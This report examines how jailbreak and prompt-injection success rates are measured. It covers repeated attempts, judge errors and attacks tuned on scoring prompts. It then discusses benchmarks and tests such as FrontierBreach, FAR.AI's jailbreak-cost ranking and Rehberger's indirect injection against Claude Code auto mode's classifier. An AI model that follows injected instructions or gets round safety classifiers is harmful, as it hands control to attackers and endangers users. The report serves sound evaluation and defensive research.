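To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the 100 prompts from MaliciousInstruct. This time they drew 49 responses to every prompt at every setting, so that each setting had the same number of tries. The chance that a single response succeeded was about 20% at nearly all settings and changed only at the most random ones. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

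These two results are compatible because the same average success rate can come from different distributions of success across prompts. Suppose one setting makes 20 of 100 prompts succeed every time and the other 80 never. Its single-response rate is 20%, and more tries still break only those 20 prompts. If another setting gives every prompt a 20% chance, the single-response rate is the same, but 49 tries will break almost all the prompts. The experiment fell between these extremes. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

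Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unmodified prompts from Chu and others' evaluation to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with highly random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had an ASR of 88%, and many of the others were below 60%, with about 50 tries per prompt. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works on 60% of prompts in 50 tries should first report the success rate for 50 tries of the plain requests.

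The 83% is weaker evidence that repeated attempts defeat serious safeguards. Llama 2 had answered 31% of those prompts on the first try, partly because many of them were not really harmful. Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless responses as successes and its errors are independent, it will mark 64% of prompts as broken after 50 responses, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

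Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can't convert one published rate into another. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack platform. In coding tasks, the ASR was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. With a 4.7% chance on every attempt, the formula would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The real rate probably rose more slowly because some tasks were far harder to attack than others. When the same model operated a computer with extended thinking on, the attacks did not succeed after 200 attempts.

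AI developers also report jailbreak results over different numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safety documentation for Opus 4.5 gives attack success rates over many attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5 gives resistance to a single attempt. Comparing the figures directly would put Anthropic's model at a disadvantage.

Cisco counted each multi-turn attack separately, and conversations averaged 4.8 attacks. If it had counted a conversation as broken whenever any of its attacks worked, Nova 2 Lite's rate could have risen from 7.89% to as much as 38%, assuming its conversations also averaged 4.8 attacks. Both figures would be correct, but a buyer would need to know which one was in the table.

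### Tuning an attack on the prompts that score it

Developing an attack usually involves trying many versions. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a jailbreak template, each with a true success rate of 10%, and tries them all on the same 50 prompts. There is about a 70% chance that at least one version will score 18% or more. If the tester reports only the best version, the reported success rate will be too high, and retesting that version on new prompts should give a rate of about 10%.

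Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreaking method as a process that takes three inputs: a model, a set of prompts and a judge. Each of them may also appear in the final test, with different consequences:

- If the prompts are the same, the score may not carry over to new requests.
- If the model is the same, the score may not carry over to other models.
- If the judge is the same, the attack may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

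Some overlap between the prompts used to develop an attack and those used to score it is legitimate. PAIR, for example, keeps rewording each request until the target answers. A real attacker with access to the target could do the same, so the resulting ASR fairly measures what this kind of attacker can achieve. An ASR is misleading when a vendor presents one template as a general jailbreak but has scored it only on the prompts used to write it. Scoring on held-out prompts, as the GCG paper does, avoids this problem.

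Defences need the same separation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the user does not have to approve each one. Apollo inserted attacks into records of coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

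The new classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The first figure alone could make the improvement look too large, because some attacks that got through once might fail on a second try anyway. Including the second figure avoids this. Anthropic reports that the miss rate for the two sets combined fell from 12% to 7%. If the old classifier also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss about 8% of them, so it seems to have improved almost as much on unseen attacks as on the ones Anthropic had studied.

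### A benchmark that advertises its success rate

PromptArmor, an AI security company, presents a high attack success rate (ASR) as a reason to trust its test, *FrontierBreach*. The test measures whether attacks hidden in business tasks can make AI agents leak data, install ransomware or manipulate systems. PromptArmor starts with tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and adds attacks modelled on those its researchers have discovered. The first advantage it lists for the test is a "leading ASR on frontier models from every provider".

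The attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. PromptArmor later added Gemini 4 Carbon, which now has the lowest rate at 2.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 are both at 10.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol is at 33.3%, and Grok 4.5 has the highest at 91.4%.

Seeking a high success rate can be sensible, because a benchmark on which every model scores 0% can't rank them or show developers what to fix. PromptArmor argues that older benchmarks rely on attacks that no longer work on the best models. But a company that develops attacks until they succeed more often than those in rival benchmarks is choosing them because they worked. The 34.9% rate comes from a deliberately strong set of attacks, so a business can't read it as the chance that an attack on its own agents will work. The ranking may also depend on which models PromptArmor used while developing the attacks.

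The meaning of the leaderboard's label "k=5" could also affect how its rates should be read. Every rate is a multiple of 1/210, which would fit either 42 scenarios run five times each or 210 scenarios that each count as a success if any of five runs works. If there are 42 scenarios, the five runs of each are not independent, so the margin of error for a model at 10.0% could be as wide as nine points, compared with the 4.2 that PromptArmor gives. If there are 210, a model at 10.0% might fail on as few as 2% of individual runs.

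### No successes in 720 attempts

A test can also make a model look safer than it would be against a determined attacker. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs. The test used 72 scenarios for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times.

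| Agent and setting | ASR |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0.00% each |
| The latest Claude models, no approval checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. If the average covers the same three Claude models, the 0.09% would be two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to prevent, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection it adds.

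The 720 attempts also give less information than attempts on 720 different scenarios would, because they are ten runs each of only 72 scenarios. The 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from 0% to about 0.5% if all 720 attempts were independent, but to about 5% if the ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome.

The more important limit is that Trajectory Labs' attacks were, according to Anthropic, optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. All the models in the table therefore faced unseen attacks, which is fairer than tuning the attacks on one of them, but nobody had searched for attacks that worked on Opus 5. Anthropic knew its older model's weaknesses and may have fixed many of them, even without access to these scenarios.

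The security researcher Johann Rehberger wanted to know how the result would hold up against an attack aimed at the new system. Later in August, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an indirect prompt injection against Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version succeeded three times out of five, and two other versions succeeded three and four times out of five.

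Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 15% to 95% for three successes and 28% to 99% for four. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", as quoted in The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026). The runs also used finished attacks against the system those attacks were designed for, so the success rate excludes any earlier versions that failed.

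Both results can be correct. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had succeeded two-thirds of the time, the overall ASR would have been only about 0.9%. One serious flaw barely changes an average over many scenarios, yet an attacker who knows about the flaw can use it every time. Rehberger's result shows that auto mode does not reliably stop prompt injection, but it doesn't show that 60% to 80% of such attacks succeed.

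Other tests support the view that the 0.00% depends heavily on the attacks. On FrontierBreach, Opus 5 had an ASR of 10.0%, although with different tasks and a lower reasoning setting. Opus 5 was more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests, so their ranking is better supported than either model's rate. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a test with 21 scenarios in which an automated attacker adapts to the target's responses. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the ASR was between 0% and 1%. They observe that most safety benchmarks use a fixed pool of attacks collected in advance, which would miss what an attacker learns during the attack.

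Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. Anthropic's announcement also said that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that users review high-stakes changes. These caveats are reasonable, but they were harder to remember than the 0.00% figure. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, so that a successful attack can do less damage.

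### Why security testers look for successes

Attackers also try different approaches, keep the ones that work and share them with others. The best attack they find matters more to a defender than the average success rate of everything they tried. NeuralTrust's single jailbreak and Rehberger's 15 runs were useful because each revealed a weakness that a developer could investigate. A tester looking for such weaknesses should follow up promising attacks instead of sampling at random.

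The success rate of the best attack found so far, measured on fresh runs, is an estimate of the least a skilled attacker could achieve, because someone may later find a better attack. In Gray Swan's contest, participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate for the full three weeks. A 0% success rate after a limited search is therefore not an upper limit for attackers who search longer or know the target better.

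Counting an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works is also reasonable when an attacker can easily retry and recognise a good answer. The test should then make as many attempts as a real attacker could. Twenty might be realistic for someone chatting anonymously with a model, but not for an attacker whose account gets blocked after three. The choice of measure also depends on the harm. One accurate answer about a biological weapon could be a disaster, whereas a company worried about rude replies from its customer service chatbot needs to know how often they happen.

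FAR.AI's ranking of models by the cost of a reliable jailbreak measures this kind of worst case more directly. Requiring reliability excludes lucky successes, and measuring the price accounts for the attacker's effort. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that the least secure model determines how safe frontier AI is as a whole. An attacker who fails against one model can switch to another, so the lowest price on the list matters more than the average.

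## Private prompt sets and how outsiders can check them

The test items in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of AI models on safety tests, are private so that they stay out of training data. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from finding most of the kinds of defects that critics have found in public sets.

### Why testers keep prompts private

If a developer has never had the prompts, a low attack success rate (ASR) can't be the result of training on them. The evidence on how much contamination changes scores is mixed, but a truly private set rules out contamination.

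Secrecy also keeps working attacks away from people who would misuse them. The testers for *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking that the data company Scale AI retired in January 2025, withheld even their statistics on which tactics worked against which model and gave them to the developers instead.

Telling a developer about a jailbreak can leave it of little use as a test, because the developer may then block that wording and little else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, though researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, took most of their jailbreak techniques from public sources and usually adapted them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact versions in circulation.

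Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep their prompts private, because publishing the whole collection would leave them with less to sell. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, for example, advertises testing against attacks that "haven't been published yet".

### What outsiders lose

People who downloaded AdvBench found most of its known defects, such as its repeated bomb-making requests. If Zou and colleagues had kept the list private, readers would have known only the number of prompts and some of their themes.

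Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a private prompt set, so a scoring mistake may never be found. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) argues that public reporting of standardised safety evaluations is vital for understanding the risks of language models.

Selection on success is the hardest defect for outsiders to find. A prompt that a vendor chose because it had already worked looks like any other prompt, so a critic would need to see the prompts the vendor rejected as well as the full list of those it used.

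The case for secrecy is stronger for finished attacks than for base prompts. A criminal learns nothing from reading a plain request for help with fraud, though a novice might learn what to ask for from a very technical request about a pathogen.

### Private prompts on other companies' servers

To test a closed model, a tester has to send every prompt to the developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model. Thousands of harmful requests from one account are easy to spot, and a developer that keeps them could train on them. The prompts would still be hidden from the public, but the developer, which has the most to gain from them, would have a copy.

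Some developers offer outside testers special data-handling terms. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that external evaluations use "zero-data-retention settings", which are meant to prevent storage of the content. It also cites a commitment by developers not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. A vendor with an ordinary customer account may not get such terms, and a tester who does get them has to trust the developer to honour them.

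The judge can also expose the prompts. Timm and colleagues score responses with GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI is one of the four companies in their ranking. The judge needs the plain request, the response and a checklist of harmful details, so it receives more than the target does. OpenAI may not have stored any of it. Testers could avoid this exposure by running the judge on their own computers, but it would have to be an open-weight model.

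A private prompt set is least likely to be contaminated the first time a tester uses it on a developer's models. Vendors could help readers by reporting how many times they had already sent the same prompts to each developer, and on what terms.

### Private items, public contests

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Chemical attacks succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and biological attacks 2.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

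The attacks come from public contests. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024, with over $1 million in prizes. In the latest, in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Gray Swan publishes the number of attempts, so readers can see how rare success was, which they couldn't tell from a collection of successful jailbreaks alone.

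The contests keep the models anonymous, so participants can't easily target a particular company. But the attacks are less secret than a set that a few employees write. Thousands of people wrote the attacks and may still have copies, and the developers of closed models could have received them during the contests.

If Gray Swan builds its benchmarks from attacks that worked in the contests, selection on success may bias the ranking, as it may bias Cisco's 2026 prompt bank. Outsiders would need the selection rule and each attack's history to measure this bias.

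Gray Swan also has customers among the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* offers testing and runtime protection to "frontier labs" and describes the contests as the source of intelligence for everything the company does. A developer that buys this testing might have trained its models against attacks similar to those used in the ranking. Gray Swan has an independence policy, a public changelog and chart data that anyone can reuse, but none of these shows how closely the private items resemble what its customers have received.

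### Four public evaluations and one new one

The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), also launched on 1 December, relies much more on public material. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, combines four public evaluations in the index with its own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which applies common jailbreak techniques.

One of the four public sets is *FORTRESS* (2025), which contains 500 adversarial prompts written by experts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt comes with a harmless counterpart and four to seven yes-or-no questions for the judge to answer. Outsiders can check the set for duplicates and bad questions, but developers have also had well over a year to train on it.

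The index scores harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything. This also limits the benefit of a crude kind of contamination, because a model that had learned to refuse anything resembling a *FORTRESS* prompt would probably refuse some of the harmless counterparts too and lose points. However, the average gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, so the penalty for refusing too much is smaller than for answering harmful requests.

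Artificial Analysis lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Gray Swan, HiddenLayer and Straiker among its partners, all of which sell security products. Nvidia and Microsoft, which make models, helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that the partners considered most serious. That is a sensible place to start, but the choice of harms affects the scores, and companies with a commercial interest influenced that choice.

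The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models without added safety filters. Artificial Analysis wants to copy what a motivated attacker would do, and such an attacker could run an open model without filters. A gap between the two kinds of model may therefore come from the filters rather than the models' training.

### Practice prompts and official prompts

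MLCommons keeps two prompt sets for version 1.0 of AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. Developers can use the practice set while they work on a model, and MLCommons holds back the official set for grading. Both sets cover the same hazards and include prompts in the style of both naive and knowledgeable users.

The jailbreak benchmark built on AILuminate initially lacked this protection. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) took the text prompts for draft version 0.5 from the practice set and combined them with widely known jailbreaks. They tested only open-weight models and reported the results anonymously, because the draft was meant to try out the method. MLCommons planned a full version 1.0 for early 2026.

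The choice of practice prompts affects the benchmark's headline figure, which is the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share with one. Suppose a model responds safely to 92% of new requests and to 80% of the same requests under attack, a gap of 12 points. If its developer has trained it on the practice prompts, the share without an attack might rise to 97%. If the attacks disguise the wording so well that the share under attack stays at 80%, the gap grows to 17 points, and the extra safety training makes the model look more fragile.

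### A price instead of a percentage

FAR.AI's ranking by the cost of a reliable jailbreak is based on tests from June and July 2026. In these tests, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They called a combination a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

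| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

An attacker picking combinations at random would need about 16 tries on average to find one that works on Grok, and about 56 for Gemini. The cost also depends on the price of each try and on a correction for jailbreaks that largely repeat one another. Because the cost estimate assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, the researchers use it to compare models and not as a market price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and says FAR.AI withheld some attacks.

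Failed combinations stay in the result and raise the cost. But the cost still depends on a fixed set of 360 requests, 72 for each domain, and different requests could change which combinations reach 75%.

Outsiders can't read the full list of requests, but Timm and colleagues describe in detail how they made it. A jailbroken DeepSeek model wrote most of the requests. Two outside specialists rated half of them on whether each was technically realistic, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has lawful uses, so outsiders know that those requests are the most open to doubt. The researchers also sent the plain requests to the target models, which refused almost all of those in these two domains.

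In testing, a combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of all 72. The final 72 include the 32 from the earlier stages, so the screening and the final score are not independent. The overlap probably has little effect because the first two thresholds are low. A combination with an underlying success rate of 70% would pass both about 93% of the time. Chance matters more in the last stage, where the same combination would reach 75% about one time in five. Some of the 63 jailbreaks for Grok may have passed by luck, but luck can't explain the contrast with the two models that had none.

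The judge's errors are a bigger concern. On 600 responses that people had also labelled, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes, and in biology it missed 33%. If it missed a third of the successes for every jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% on average and fail the 75% test. The misses can't be that evenly spread, since ten expert-made combinations passed in biology for the older Grok 4.3. None passed for Grok 4.5, but that is weaker evidence of safety than a zero in cyber would be, because the judge missed only 11.4% of successes there. Readers can work this out because FAR.AI published the error rates, which reveal nothing dangerous.

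FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its findings before publication and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. This lets some outsiders check the findings, but it also lets developers prepare for the jailbreaks in that version before the next round.

### What each kind of check can find

A vendor with a private set can give outsiders some means of checking it without publishing everything.

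| Check | What it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| List fixed in advance, with a published hash | Prompts added, dropped or swapped after the test | Duplicates, impossible requests, and trial runs before the vendor fixed the list |
| Random sample of prompts | Impossible or permitted requests, and large groups of duplicates | Small groups of duplicates, and why the vendor chose each prompt |
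| Verdict for each item, without its text | Items that always fail or always succeed | Whether the item or the model is responsible |
| Inspection by an auditor | Almost any defect, if the records are complete | Anything missing from the records, and the auditor's own bias |
| Publication of retired items | Defects in the old items | Defects in the current items |
| Public and private results side by side | A gap that might come from contamination or selection | The cause of the gap, and faults that both sets share |

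#### Fixing the list and publishing a hash

A vendor can promise to choose its prompts before the test and report the result for every one. Others can check this promise using a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a text. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code or to recover a long, random text from its code.

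The vendor would:

1. write down the prompts, the attacks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule;
2. add a different long random string to each prompt and calculate a hash for each result;
3. publish the numbered list of hashes, with the rules, before testing;
4. run the test and report the result for the whole list;
5. release a prompt with its random string whenever someone needs to check it.

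Anyone can then recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. Without the random strings, an outsider could hash every AdvBench prompt and look for matches in the vendor's list. This would expose the reuse of public prompts, but it would also reveal part of the private set. The random strings prevent such matching. They also hide exact duplicates, which would otherwise have identical hashes. Near-duplicates have different hashes with or without the random strings.

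A valid hash doesn't rule out selection on success. A vendor could try 1,000 prompts, keep those that worked and only then publish their hashes. Every hash would match, but the official test would give an inflated success rate. A vendor could also publish hashes for several lists and report only the best result, unless it has to account for all of them.

Rules about who chooses the prompts can help. At Scale AI, ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, 91.5% of them without aiming at any particular model. A colleague who had not seen any model's responses made the selection, removing duplicates and poor prompts. The team also left out 212 practice prompts that it had tried on models outside the ranking. This is a good procedure, but outsiders cannot check whether the company's staff followed it.

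#### Releasing a random sample

The vendor should not choose the sample, because it could pick its best prompts. It can publish the hashes of its prompts first, then use a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a later public lottery, to select which prompts to release. The hashes prevent the vendor from swapping in better prompts after the draw.

Suppose the set has 1,000 prompts and the vendor releases 50. If 5% of the set is impossible to answer, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one such prompt. If readers find none, the true share could still be as high as 7%.

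A sample is much worse at finding duplicates, because both copies have to be in it. Even if every one of the 1,000 prompts had one duplicate in the set, a sample of 50 would contain only about one pair on average. Large groups of similar prompts are easier to find, and a random tenth of AdvBench would include two or three of its 24 bomb requests. The vendor could help outsiders find pairs too by releasing each sampled prompt's closest match in the full set.

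Released prompts are no longer private, so the vendor has to replace them before the next test. Publishing the finished attacks as well would let outsiders repeat part of the test. It would also help attackers, so it is safer for mild topics than for weapons.

#### Releasing verdicts without the prompts

The grid of verdicts from Stanford AIMS Lab covers 48 items and shows each item's identifier but not its text. If a vendor did the same, readers could recalculate the attack success rate, compare models prompt by prompt and look for odd items. An item on which every attack fails might be impossible, and one that every model answers without an attack might be a permitted request.

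These are only clues, since an item might also fail on every model because all of them have strong safeguards on that topic. Matching results can suggest duplicates, but one verdict from each of six models allows only 64 possible patterns, so many unrelated items will match by chance. Results from dozens of models would be more useful.

#### Letting an auditor inspect the set

An auditor who reads all the prompts can count near-duplicates, mark unanswerable requests and recheck the judge's verdicts. To check whether the vendor chose prompts because they had already succeeded, the auditor also needs the rejected prompts and a record of earlier runs. Goel and colleagues recommend keeping a log of prompts, responses, times, model versions and attack settings, and a registry of hashes. If the log is complete, the auditor can tell from its dates whether the vendor tried the prompts before choosing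 them. The auditor could then report the number of duplicates, unanswerable requests and earlier successes without publishing any prompts.

The public still has to trust the auditor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard of independence for outside AI evaluators, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because it can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. An auditor of prompt sets would have a similar incentive to please the vendor if the vendor paid for the audit and chose the next auditor. That incentive would be weaker if a group of customers paid or a rule required auditors to rotate.

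#### Retiring old prompts

A vendor can replace some of its prompts at each round of testing and publish the retired ones, with responses where that is safe. Critics can then examine the retired prompts as closely as they have examined AdvBench. The current prompts probably have similar faults if the vendor made them in the same way.

If the vendor retires prompts that no longer work and keeps those that do, it selects for successful prompts again at every round, and the ASR can stay high even while models improve. Retiring prompts at random avoids this. It also allows a fair test for contamination, because the published and unpublished prompts should be equally hard on average.

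Replacing prompts makes scores harder to compare over time. The vendor can run the old and new sets on the same model before switching, so that readers can separate a change in the test from a change in the models.

#### Reporting public and private results together

A vendor can run a public prompt set alongside its private one, with the same attacks, judge and number of attempts. Outsiders can then repeat the public test. If they get a very different rate from the vendor's, they have reason to doubt the vendor's attacks, judge or reporting on the private set too.

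A gap between the vendor's own rates on public and private prompts is harder to interpret. It could mean that developers have trained on the public prompts, that the private prompts are harder to refuse, or that the vendor chose the private prompts because they worked. Lakera, for example, kept its strongest attacks private, so they score higher than its public ones. On the Artificial Analysis index, a model that does worse on AA-Safety-Adversarial than on the public evaluations may be weaker against that test's jailbreak techniques. Similar rates aren't conclusive either, since the two sets may share faults.
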